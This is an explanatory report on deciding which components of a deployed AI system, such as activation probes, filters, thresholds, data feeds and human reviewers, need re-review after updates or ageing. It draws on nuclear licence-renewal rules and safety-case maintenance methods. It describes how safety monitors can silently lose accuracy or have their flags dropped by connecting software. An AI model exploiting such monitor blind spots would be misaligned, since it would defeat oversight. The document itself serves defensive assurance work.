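# Which components of a deployed AI system need re-review after updates or ageing

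## The components of a deployed AI system and what re-review means

A deployed AI system is a model and everything an organisation puts around it: standing instructions, filters, monitors, thresholds, data feeds, the software that joins these parts, and the people who check the outputs. A component is any part that someone can change separately. Re-review means establishing again, after the first approval, that a component or the whole system is still fit for its use. It may follow a new model version, a supplier's change to a data format, or the passing of a year, and someone has to decide which components to check again.

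Checking every component is the cautious approach, but few organisations can afford it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants for NIST, the US standards agency. Several participants said the cost of comprehensive monitoring was a barrier, and others described difficulty keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. A hospital that needs three weeks for a full review, for example, cannot keep up if its suppliers change something every two weeks.

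Checking only the model takes less work, but it can miss the fault altogether. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the University of Michigan's hospitals. Every morning, software compared outpatients' prescriptions for a class of blood thinners with patient data from the previous 24 hours. When a dose no longer fitted the prescribing rules, the software sent a message to the prescriber or a pharmacist. In May 2024 the hospital upgraded its record system, and a programming error introduced by the upgrade kept the software from evaluating any prescription written afterwards. The median number of messages fell from 28 a month to 9. The software used fixed rules and no language model, but the case is still relevant to AI systems because re-testing the dosing rules alone would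 presumably have found nothing wrong.

### An invented hospital assistant and its components

An invented example is a hospital AI assistant that drafts replies to messages patients send through an online portal. A nurse reads, edits and sends each draft.

Real hospitals run systems much like it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots ran mainly inside the Epic record system, often with GPT-4, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks and started from the draft in 58% of cases. More than a tenth of the suggested text survived into the reply in fewer than half of those cases, so the clinicians' review substantially changed what was sent.

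The components of the invented assistant are these:

| Component | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight language model | Writes the draft | The hospital's IT team, which holds a copy of the weights; a hosting contractor, who may compress them to save money |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights, trained on the hospital's past replies | The hospital's data team |
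| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every message | The IT team, in minutes |
| Activation probe | Reads the model's internal numerical states and scores each message for harmful requests, such as a question about a fatal dose | The data team |
| Probe threshold | Fixes the score at which the probe raises a flag; the team chose it to flag 1% of harmless messages | Anyone with administrator rights |
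| Text filter | Blocks drafts that contain, say, another patient's name | An outside supplier, without notice |
| Retrieval index | Supplies passages from clinical guidelines | The data team; the guidelines' publishers, who revise the originals |
| Data feed | Supplies medications, allergies and test results from the patient's record | The record system's supplier, during upgrades that may not list every altered field |
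| Connecting software | Carries messages, scores and flags between the other parts, and withholds the draft when the probe raises a flag | The IT team; outside programmers, through new releases of the code libraries it uses |
| Nurse | Reads, corrects and approves each reply | Nursing managers, through staffing, workload and training |
| Log dashboard | Counts messages, flags, edits and errors | The IT team |
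| Test set | Holds labelled messages for re-testing the probe and the filter | The data team |

A guardrail blocks, rewrites or redirects inputs or outputs, as the text filter does. A monitor observes the system and flags conditions relevant to safety. The probe is a monitor. Its flags go to a rule in the connecting software that withholds the draft, and that rule is a guardrail.

The probe depends more closely on the model than the filter does. At each layer, a language model represents a message as a long list of numbers, called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. The probe's weights suit the activations of one version of the model. Duan (2026) explains in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that text filters are easier to move from one model to another, though they have no access to the internal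 states. The model's open weights also matter, because a hospital that rented a closed model over the internet would normally have no access to the activations, and the supplier could replace the model.

Prompts and data feeds affect a system's replies more than their appearance as minor settings suggests. The deployment described in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* went through several rounds of prompt revision, and its model had access to a patient's medications but not the notes from clinic visits. Changing either the prompts or the data feed would alter the drafts even if the model stayed the same. Connecting software is even easier to overlook. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) describes a case in which a detector picked up the relevant evidence, but the surrounding framework dropped it before anything could act on it.

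### Updates and ageing

An update is a deliberate change to a component by the operator or a supplier. Ageing happens when an unchanged component becomes less fit for use because its inputs, users, threats or surroundings have changed. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes reply-drafting models built on a hospital's stored replies, with a data set created on March 7, 2023. The paper lists as a limitation that the replies take no account of guidelines revised later, which is an example of ageing. The adapter in the invented assistant has the same weakness, as does the retrieval index if nobody rebuilds it after a guideline changes.

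The same change can be an update to one component and ageing in another. When the record supplier renames a field, the data feed has been updated. The model that reads the feed is unchanged, but it has aged because it may now draft replies without the patient's allergy information. A probe can age in the same way when its model is updated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that operators often train activation monitors once and then keep them fixed while the model changes. Re-review should therefore cover both the changed component and the components connected to it.

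Some systems learn in use, which makes updates even harder to distinguish from ageing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, treats continuous learning as a kind of internal drift and scheduled retraining as a modification that someone must manage. The invented assistant does not learn in use, so it avoids this problem.

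An update happens on a known date, so a rule can require re-review when it happens. Ageing has no such date, so people notice it only through measurements or scheduled checks. Even after an update, the people affected may not know or believe that it caused a problem. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes how infusion pumps stopped receiving flow rates automatically from the record system. Staff asked whether recent upgrades to the record and pharmacy systems were responsible, at first without success. Pump logs then showed 80 to 90 failures over the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month, and the upgrades proved to be the cause.

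A version record shortens such arguments. *Statement 7* of the Australian government's AI standard asks agencies to consider versioning training data and models as well as code, and extends the duty to capture such information to third-party tools. But if a supplier changes a hosted filter without telling anyone, the hospital's record will show no change, and the effect will look like ageing.

### How to measure a detector

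Re-testing a probe or a filter means calculating a few numbers. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's test set has 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. The probe gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.80.

Ten of the 1,000 harmless messages score above 0.80, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the probe flags, is 1%. Seventy of the 100 harmful messages also score above 0.80, so the true-positive rate, often called recall, is 70%. These two rates at the threshold in use are the detector's operating point. With a lower threshold of 0.60, the probe might catch 88 of the harmful messages but also flag 50 of the harmless ones, giving the nurses five times as many false alarms to sort through.

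The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one harmful and one harmless message, in which the harmful message has the higher score. If this is true of 96,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs, the AUC is 0.96. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Since only the order of the scores counts, lowering every score by 0.1 would leave the AUC at 0.96, but with the threshold unchanged, the probe would now miss every harmful message that used to score between 0.80 and 0.90. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the AUC alone how many harmful messages its probe catches today. Duan records both the AUC and the recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

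Small test sets limit what a re-test can show. With 100 harmful messages, the 70% catch rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction. A drop to 45% on a fresh sample of the same size would be evidence of decline, but a drop to 65% would not.

### Monitoring, review and re-assessment

People use "monitoring" for very different activities. Rao and colleagues define it as any type of measurement after deployment, including repeated evaluation. For deciding what to re-review, it is more useful to limit the term to continuous observation of the running system and to treat periodic testing against known answers as a separate activity. *Statement 38* of the Australian standard makes this distinction. One criterion requires periodic testing after deployment, and others require agencies to monitor drift, system logs, safety and whether human oversight is working.

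A dashboard cannot replace a test, as the numbers above show. Suppose the invented assistant receives 10,000 messages a week, of which 10 are harmful. At its operating point, the probe catches 7 of these and raises about 100 false alarms, for a total of about 107 flags. If the true-positive rate halves to 35%, the weekly count drops to about 103, well within the ordinary week-to-week variation of about ten. Nobody looking at the dashboard would notice that the probe was missing about two-thirds of harmful messages. To detect the loss, the hospital has to run the probe on messages whose correct labels it already knows. In live use, such labels are often late, expensive or missing, a difficulty that Rao and colleagues found both in the literature and among their workshop participants.

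Dashboards work better for sudden collapses. Anyone who plots the monthly message count would see a fall like Michigan's, from 28 to 9. But someone has to plot it, because users have nothing to report when an alert fails to appear. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* says that when defects suppress hospital alerts, the loss can go undetected for long periods. Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the signal. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a European training text, calls monitoring useless without a plan for how to react.

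A trigger is an event, measurement or date that obliges someone to re-assess a component or the system. Kapusta and colleagues require a fresh assessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. They leave each system's own plan to set the intervals and define which events count. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance for American hospitals from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork, because the stakes are higher. It also advises hospitals to set up channels for vendors to report changes that might call for an unplanned performance check. For the invented hospital, that would mean a clause in the filter supplier's contract requiring such reports, which would help only as far as the supplier kept to it.

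A trigger can lead to a re-test of one component or to a larger task, a re-assessment of the whole system. Re-testing the probe, for example, means running it on the test set and comparing the rates with last year's. Re-assessing the system means checking whether the claims that justified its approval still hold with the current components. The two can give different results. The probe may pass its re-test while the connecting software no longer acts on its flags. Or the probe may do worse than last year without undermining a claim that depends on the nurse reading every message. A relied-on component is one whose failure would make a safety claim false. An organisation can look up which components these are if it has set out its claims in a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence.

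Rao and colleagues list the scope and frequency of monitoring, and the criteria for re-evaluation, among the field's open questions. Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem. Laws, company policies and the practice of older safety-critical industries set out when an operator must review a system again and how to choose what to review, but they do not measure how often a given component fails. Researchers measure this in experiments by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and recording what breaks, usually on models much smaller than commercial ones. Evidence about ageing has to come mostly from observing systems in use, where several things change at once and causes are hard to separate. Incident reports describe failures that had real consequences, but only those that somebody noticed.

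## How nuclear regulators decide which components to review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear power plant for up to 40 years. To run it for longer, the owner must apply to renew the licence. The NRC's renewal rule, Part 54 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, has two main steps for deciding which of the plant's thousands of parts need a dedicated ageing review. The first step, scoping, identifies the parts that matter to safety. The second, screening, selects from these the parts whose decline ordinary maintenance would probably miss.

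The NRC issued its license renewal rule in 1991 and narrowed it in 1995, after trying it out with prospective applicants. *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995) gives the agency's reasons for the changes and its answers to critics.

### The three scoping tests

The tests are in eCFR's *§ 54.4 Scope*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A component is in scope if it meets any one of them:

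- The safety-function test covers components that must keep working during and after the accidents the plant's designers planned for. Their job is to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down safely, or to prevent or limit harmful exposure outside the plant.
- The support-failure test covers components with no safety job of their own whose failure could stop one of those functions.
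- The compliance test covers components that the operator's safety analyses rely on to show that the plant meets five named regulations. These deal with fire, electrical equipment in harsh conditions, thermal shock to the reactor vessel, a failure of automatic shutdown, and a total loss of power.

The support-failure test can bring non-safety equipment into scope. For example, a tank with no earthquake protection may be in scope if it stands beside a safety pump, because it could fall on the pump. When a component has several functions, the review covers only the one that brought it into scope, which the NRC calls its intended function.

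The 1991 rule had a fourth test, which covered everything with an operating requirement in the plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists what must be working while the reactor runs. The NRC dropped this test because it included items such as weather instruments and earthquake monitors, which have little or no direct bearing on public safety.

The NRC also limited how far the support-failure test reaches. A pump needs power, the power supply needs cooling, and the cooling needs controls, so a reviewer could follow such a chain through the whole plant. Applicants therefore need not consider a hypothetical failure arising from links between systems if it is absent from the plant's licensing documents and has never happened before. Some commenters wanted the test to cover only parts whose failure would "directly" prevent a safety function. The agency refused because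 some plants' documents may require the applicant to follow a failure through second-, third- or fourth-level support systems.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a broader review that included all non-safety equipment, because a failure could go unnoticed for a long time and set off a series of other failures. NRC replied that its tests for inclusion already focused on the most important equipment. It also rejected a proposal from Illinois to use each plant's probabilistic risk calculations to decide what to review, because existing licences rested largely on fixed engineering criteria and the agency had no adequate controls on the calculations.

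### Why only passive, long-lived parts get an ageing review

A component in scope gets a dedicated ageing review only if it is both passive and long-lived. A passive component works without moving parts and without changing its configuration or properties. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety*, a staff guide to the process, lists about twenty kinds, including pipes, pump casings, cables and the reactor vessel. Pumps, valves, relays and batteries are active because, for example, a pump moves, a relay switches, and a battery's chemistry changes as it discharges. A component is long-lived unless the operator replaces it at set intervals.

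The NRC left active parts out of the review because their decline is easier to see. An operator can measure a pump's flow or a valve's closing time and compare the result with the required figure. With a pipe, the operator can only measure something related to its strength, such as wall thickness, so inspection alone cannot show whether the pipe would survive an earthquake.

The exclusion also depended on the maintenance rule, a separate regulation that the NRC adopted in 1991. It requires operators either to monitor important equipment against performance goals or to show that preventive maintenance keeps it in order. They must evaluate the results at least every two years. Operators also test equipment that normally stands idle. Typically at least once every 18 months, they simulate a major loss of cooling water together with a loss of outside power, and check that generators, pumps and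 valves respond as an accident would require. Between these tests, they test single components monthly or quarterly.

Two commenters pointed out that the maintenance rule would not take effect until July 1996. The NRC answered that its inspectors had found existing maintenance generally adequate, and that operators in five pilot inspections had largely been able to comply with the rule using their existing practices. This was reasonable evidence that maintenance programmes existed and worked, but five inspections were a small sample for a decision about every plant in the country.

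Another commenter asked about manual valves that workers rarely turn but that emergency procedures depend on. NRC replied that the maintenance rule covers these valves too, so operators must either do preventive maintenance on them or monitor them. The commenter had asked for evidence that the valves would work, and NRC's reply shows only that operators are required to keep them working. How often to test such a valve can be calculated.

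A commenter wanted NRC to leave cables out of the review because, outside harsh environments, a short circuit or a break would show up at once in normal operation. NRC disagreed because heat and radiation can crack a cable's insulation, and no known method could reliably measure the extent of the damage. Its main worry was that a deteriorated cable might work until an accident put it under stress, and then fail when the plant most needed it.

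An ageing review can cover only part of a component. A pump's casing is reviewed because it holds in pressurised water without moving, but the pumping action is not. A passive part is exempt if the operator replaces it on a schedule, because it is discarded before much damage can build up. A part that is replaced when it looks worn is not automatically exempt. The applicant must first justify leaving it out of the review, and NRC would generally expect a way of measuring wear, a schedule for measuring it and a limit at which the part is replaced.

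In 1995, NRC also changed the purpose of the review. The 1991 rule had required applicants to identify the mechanisms of ageing, such as corrosion and embrittlement, but NRC came to think that this "could constitute an open-ended research project". Since 1995, applicants have had to show that each reviewed component will keep performing its function, regardless of how it is ageing. Illinois objected that nobody can manage the effects of ageing without some understanding of the causes. NRC partly agreed, saying that routine checks can look for lost performance, but an operator who finds a loss must then work out what caused it.

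### Calculations with an expiry date

Some safety conclusions depend on calculations based on an assumed 40-year life. The NRC calls these calculations time-limited ageing analyses, and an applicant must deal with them separately from the screening step. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines them by six conditions. The analysis must concern something in scope, account for ageing, use a period set by the current licence, and have mattered to a safety decision. It must also support a conclusion about whether the component can do its job, and be part of the plant's licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and written commitments that apply to the plant. Typical subjects are metal fatigue and neutron embrittlement of the reactor vessel.

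An applicant has three acceptable ways to deal with such an analysis. Take a hypothetical pipe joint whose designers assumed that the plant would heat up and cool down 200 times in 40 years:

1. The applicant can show that the analysis remains valid. If the plant has gone through 90 cycles in its first 30 years, it will reach about 180 by year 60 at the same rate, which is still below 200.
2. The applicant can extend the analysis. If the plant has already gone through 150 cycles, it is heading for 300, so engineers must recalculate the fatigue for 300 cycles and see whether the joint stays within its limit.
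3. The applicant can manage the ageing instead. If the recalculation fails, or nobody wants to attempt it, the operator can inspect the joint regularly and repair or replace it before it cracks.

This requirement catches problems that screening would miss. It applies to both active and passive equipment, and it covers calculations that NRC never reviewed. The agency expected only a small number of these calculations at each plant, but rechecking old assumptions can still be expensive for the owner. At Yankee Rowe, a plant in Massachusetts, the owner retired the reactor rather than demonstrate that its pressure vessel still met the licensing basis. NRC called this an economic decision, but accepted that work on a renewal can put a plant's current operation at risk. Operators may therefore have a motive not to examine old assumptions too closely.

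### Checking what the applicant left out

NRC staff concentrate on finding components missing from the applicant's list. According to the staff guide, applicants may include more than the rule requires, so staff do not have to review the parts of a system that an applicant has already put in scope. Including an unnecessary component only creates some extra work for the applicant, but one that is left out may get no ageing review for the whole of the new licence. Staff look for omissions by comparing the application with plant drawings, the plant's safety analysis report and other licensing documents. At the screening step, they check again that the applicant has not dropped anything passive and long-lived.

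The check works only if the reviewer has a record of the plant that is independent of the applicant's list. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an inventory of everything running, drawn from deployment records and supplier contracts.

The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make these reviews less frequent by extending renewed licences. It would also let applicants propose alternative criteria based on risk and performance, and cut some of the paperwork. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the renewal term would be 40 years instead of 20, and quotes the agency's argument that most US reactors already run under renewed licences with approved ageing programmes. The proposal's summary lists no change to the three scoping tests, but the alternative criteria might let an applicant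 argue for a different set of components.

Public comment on the proposed rule closed on August 31. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final rule, but the NRC's chairman said in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the commissioners' review might extend into early 2027.

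### A broad review every ten years

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards for its member states, instead recommends a comprehensive review of all the important aspects of safety, typically every ten years, in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). A draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535), had gone to member states for comment by August 2025. It divides the review into 14 safety factors. Four concern the plant itself, including its design and ageing. The rest cover safety analysis, performance and experience, management, and the effect on the environment. Human factors and emergency planning have separate headings.

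The operator reviews each factor and then combines the findings in a global assessment, which also considers how weaknesses in different factors might interact. The process may take up to three years.

The two approaches differ over how much routine oversight can miss. The NRC holds that everyday regulation is adequate for nearly everything except the ageing of certain parts, so a renewal should cover only that ageing. The IAEA draft says that routine reviews, and special reviews after major events, are generally not comprehensive enough. Its reasons for a review every ten years include many that would not appear on a list of hardware, such as new safety standards, turnover of experienced staff, new hazards near the site, and the cumulative effect of many modifications. It accepts that a country may instead deal with these matters continuously, if the work is broad, frequent and rigorous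 enough to meet the same objectives.

The draft also warns against tying the interval to refuelling or even to replacing whole power modules. By the same reasoning, installing a new model in an AI system would not justify postponing reviews of the data feed, staff training or threat assessment, because it does not renew them.

### The hospital assistant under the same tests

The NRC wrote its tests for reactors, so applying them to the invented hospital assistant is only an illustration. Suppose the hospital approved the assistant based on three claims: it withholds the draft for most harmful requests, no reply contains another patient's data, and no reply conflicts with the patient's medications or allergies. Suppose hospital policy also requires a yearly test of the detectors. The screening question is whether normal use or an existing routine check would reveal a component's decline.

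| Component (invented example) | Scoping test it meets | Would its decline show? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Safety function: flags harmful requests | No: a missed message looks like a harmless one | Dedicated review |
| Probe threshold | Safety function: decides which scores raise a flag | Partly: anyone can read the setting, but not whether it still suits the probe | Dedicated review, with the probe |
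| Text filter | Safety function: blocks other patients' data | Partly: a nurse may notice a stranger's name, but perhaps not a wrong test result | Dedicated review |
| Nurse | Safety function: corrects conflicts with the record | No: careless approval looks like approval of a good draft | Dedicated review |
| Connecting software | Safety function: withholds flagged drafts | Yes, if someone counts withheld drafts: about 107 a week would drop to none | Routine check |
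| Language model | Support failure: the probe reads its activations | Poor drafts would show; a loss of fit with the probe would not | Dedicated review of the fit with the probe |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Support failure: alters the same activations | As for the model | As for the model |
| System prompt | Support failure: new wording may shift the activations | As for the model | As for the model |
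| Data feed | Support failure: the nurse checks drafts against its data | No: a missing allergy looks like no allergy | Dedicated review |
| Retrieval index | Support failure: an outdated passage may mislead the nurse | No, but the data team rebuilds it every month | None beyond the scheduled rebuild |
| Test set | Compliance: the yearly test depends on it | No: old messages may go on giving good scores | Dedicated review |
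| Log dashboard | None, strictly | Mostly: a frozen count is obvious | Routine check |

The language model matters to safety, and so is in scope, because the probe depends on its internal states. Its main job is writing drafts, but none of the three claims relies on the drafts being good, because the nurse is there to correct them. As with the pump and its casing, people watch the model's main function every day but not the one that matters to safety.

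None of the three tests covers the dashboard, because no safety function stops if it breaks. But the connecting software can go without a dedicated review only because the dashboard would show a sudden drop in withheld drafts. The hospital should add the dashboard to its list and make sure that the dashboard counts withheld drafts as well as flags. The NRC faced a similar problem when it excused active equipment from the ageing review, but it could rely on a maintenance rule that it had the power to enforce, while the hypothetical hospital has only its own procedures.

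Screening saves this hospital less work than it saves a power plant. Nine of the 12 components still need some dedicated review, mainly because an AI component that has stopped working properly usually keeps producing output that looks normal. Including the nurse in the table also departs from Part 54, which covers equipment and structures but not people. The IAEA's approach fits the nurse better because it has a heading for human factors.

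### Where the comparison breaks down

Comparisons between nuclear technology and AI are common, but many people distrust them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, on subjects from arms races to domestic safety regulation. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that its development is fast and uncertain. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The difficulty of detection matters more for treaties than for a hospital examining its own software, but several other differences directly affect the choice of components to review.

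For AI components, "passive" is best defined as meaning that normal use does not reveal a component's decline. This definition keeps the NRC's reason for the category, which is that the decline of some parts is hard to observe. The NRC's own definition would exclude too much, because it counts a transistor as active on the grounds that it changes state. By that standard all running software is active, and the whole hospital assistant would drop out of the ageing review. Under the adapted definition, a routine test can change a component's classification. If the data team sent labelled harmful messages through the live system every week, a serious decline in the probe would show up within a few weeks, much as a monthly test reveals a fault in a standby pump. The probe might then no longer need a dedicated review.

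Ageing in a power plant is generally gradual, so inspectors have several chances to catch it. Model weights do not corrode, so a model ages only through changes around it, and these can be abrupt. For example, a renamed data field can make a model unfit for use immediately.

This also weakens two of the three ways to deal with an analysis that has an expiry date. An engineer can count heating cycles and project them forward, but there is no comparable formula for how quickly a probe will lose accuracy as patients change the way they write. Suppose the hospital approved the probe based on a test with messages from one year. Repeating the test with recent messages would establish the probe's accuracy today. The hospital would have much less basis for saying that the result will hold for another two years, so it would have to rely mainly on continued checking. The assumptions that expire are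 also different, because a change of model version or a new method of attack can invalidate a test before any scheduled expiry date.

AI components change far more often than reactor parts. Reactor operators handle deliberate modifications under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, so licence renewal can focus on ageing. Modifications and ageing are harder to separate in an AI system, and an update can change the scoping result. If the hypothetical hospital began sending routine appointment replies without a nurse's approval, the model's accuracy would become a safety function for those replies. The table would immediately be out of date, so the hospital would need to repeat the scoping tests after every significant update. This is practical only if the tests take hours rather than months.

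AI operators should be most cautious about copying the NRC's limit on hypothetical failures. Reactor owners can ignore certain undocumented chains of failure because such chains would probably have appeared during the industry's decades of operating experience. An AI system that has run for six months has almost no such record, and many of the ways it could fail have not happened yet. The Sierra Club's worry about unnoticed failures therefore applies more strongly to the hospital than it did to the power plants. The hospital still needs some limit, because following every possible chain is no more practical there. A workable limit might be to trace each safety function back through every component that supplies it with data, settings or internal states, whether or not that link has ever failed.

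The tests also require a written record of what the plant relies on. For a reactor, that record is the licensing basis, built up over decades of commitments to the regulator, which both the applicant and the regulator's staff can search. The three claims in the hospital example were invented, and a real hospital may never have written its own down. Without them, nobody can tell which failures would matter.

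## Tracing components from a written safety argument

A safety case starts with claims like the hospital's three and records the support for each one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant withholds the draft for most harmful requests". Evidence establishes a fact, as a test result does. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. People writing a safety case usually split a broad claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to test.

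Each piece of evidence in a safety case comes from testing or examining particular components, so a reader can find the components the case relies on by working down from the top claim to the evidence. The nuclear scoping tests also identify the components that matter to safety, but a safety case adds the reason for trusting each one. After a change, the operator can see which tests to repeat.

Evidence also depends on assumptions. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and context, including assumptions and operating limits. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of a buzzer in British trains that sounds when a driver passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers will respond. If the buzzer sounds too often, they may learn to cancel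 it without thinking. The argument would then lose part of its support, even though the equipment has not changed.

### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, of the University of York, developed their method in the 1990s after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Safety cases were long documents in which it was hard to see what depended on what, so the response to a change was often a matter of opinion. Their method first finds the damage and then repairs it. Applied to a changed component, it comes down to four steps:

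1. Mark the changed component, and note any assumption that the change calls into question.
2. Find the evidence that someone produced with the old version.
3. Follow the links from that evidence up to the claims it supports. If an assumption has changed, also check everything below the claim it belongs to, because the lower claims inherit it.
4. Decide whether each item still holds, needs re-testing or must be replaced.

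The links show only where a change could damage the safety argument. An engineer must decide which items the change actually affects. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong one can hide the consequences of a change.

Kelly and McDermid illustrate the method with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The top claim in the safety argument is that the software always responds in under 5 seconds. Tests support this claim, as does an analysis of the code that gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds. Later, someone discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The analysis no longer counts, but the tests still support the 5-second claim, so the engineers have time to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, they amend the 2.7-second claim and leave the top claim unchanged. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend building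 in safety margins and independent kinds of evidence from the start.

### A change to the hospital's retrieval index

Suppose that during the monthly rebuild of the retrieval index, the invented hospital's data team also shortens the guideline passages from about 400 words to about 100 to make drafts appear faster. The change affects the claim that no reply conflicts with the patient's medications or allergies. No sample of replies could prove that a conflict will never happen, so the hospital's safety case allows at most one conflicting reply per 1,000 sent.

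The argument for this limit is that if at most 2% of drafts conflict with the record, and nurses miss at most 5% of those, then at most 0.1% of sent replies will conflict with it. The table lists what the argument depends on and what the hospital decides about each item.

| Item (invented example) | Evidence | Did the evidence use the old index? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim: at most 2% of drafts conflict with the record | A pharmacist checked 1,000 drafts and found 12 conflicts | Yes | Re-test |
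| Sub-claim: nurses correct at least 95% of conflicting drafts | In a trial, nurses corrected 292 of 300 planted conflicts, with the guideline passages on screen | Yes | Re-test |
| Sub-claim: nurses see complete medication and allergy data | The IT team compared the data feed with 500 patient records | No | Still holds |
| Assumption: each passage includes the warnings that go with its advice | The data team read 50 of the longer passages | Yes | Replace |

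The hospital first marks the index as changed from version 5 to version 6 and notes that shorter passages may separate advice from its warnings. It then searches for evidence that used version 5 and finds the pharmacist's check, the nurses' trial and the inspection of passages. It follows the links from all three up to the one-in-1,000 limit. The hospital keeps the comparison of patient records because it did not involve the index, and records that reason.

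The pharmacist now checks another 1,000 drafts and finds 31 conflicts. One draft recommends ibuprofen to a patient on blood thinners because the warning ended up in a different passage. With 3.1% of drafts in conflict and the nurses missing up to 5% of those, about 1.6 sent replies in 1,000 could conflict, which is over the limit.

The hospital could accept a weaker limit, stop using the assistant for questions about medication, or repair the index. It chooses the repair, and the data team attaches each warning to every passage it applies to. The resulting version 7 is another change, so the hospital repeats the four steps. It replaces the old assumption with the assumption that the indexing program attaches the warnings correctly, and supports this by comparing every passage with the original guideline. The pharmacist finds 11 conflicts in 1,000 new drafts. The hospital repeats the nurses'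 trial only after these checks, because the trial is expensive and would have been wasted on version 6. The nurses correct 293 of 300 planted conflicts, and the original limit holds again.

### Finding the affected evidence automatically

The search in the second step is easy with four items but hard with hundreds. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, by Jaradat, Graydon and Iain Bate, proposes attaching a manifest to each piece of evidence, listing its inputs and their versions. A program could then find all the evidence that used an outdated version. If the inputs had manifests too, the program could follow longer chains, such as a durability test result used in a failure analysis that was itself used in a third document. In the paper's example of a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles, an engineer merges two software tasks, which moves the design from version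 1.0 to 1.1. The program would then flag an analysis of the old design. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not yet built or evaluated such a program.

Manifests would take the invented hospital little effort, because a test script can record the version numbers itself. Like any version record, though, they would not show changes that a supplier makes without notice. Lee and colleagues describe such changes as a problem with language models that third parties maintain.

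Version numbers also change for trivial reasons, so engineers need a way to sort the results. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for safety cases that follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The algorithm marks an item in the safety case "revise" if it mentions something that has changed, "recheck" if it may no longer be true, and "reuse" otherwise.

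They tried it on an example from the standard, a powered sliding door that must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a separate switch cuts the door's power as a second safeguard. When they removed the switch from the design, the algorithm marked eight items for revision and four for rechecking. One refinement of the method also raises the standard of testing for the control unit, although the unit hasn't changed, because it is now the only safeguard. The invented hospital would face the same problem if it removed its text filter, since only the nurses could then stop one patient's data from being sent to another patient.

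Kokaly and colleagues counted two units of work for each revision and one for each recheck. The total was 48 units when the links led to whole claims, and 28 when they led to the individual names within a claim. The saving is plausible, but the units are assumptions and the example is small, so nobody can estimate from it how many hours a company would save. They left a large industrial trial for later. Their method also cannot be used to identify which new claims a safety case needs when someone adds a component.

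A system's surroundings can change while every version number stays the same. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) describe a driverless factory vehicle that may be safe in one factory but not in another. Part of its safety argument is that braking for a false alarm is only a nuisance, which is true only if whatever is following the vehicle stays far enough back to stop in time. They turned this assumption into a formula, tagged it with terms such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance", and stored it in a database. An engineer who plans to bring in heavier carts, for instance, could search for "braking distance", find the assumption, and calculate whether it still holds.

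The paper describes three levels of response. If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer only updates the stored values. If some of it fails, more data or testing may restore it. People may have to rewrite the argument if it no longer fits the system, for example because a different type of vision model has replaced the old one. The paper also presents a prototype that highlights invalid evidence in red, but it reports no figures on how often a search misses something.

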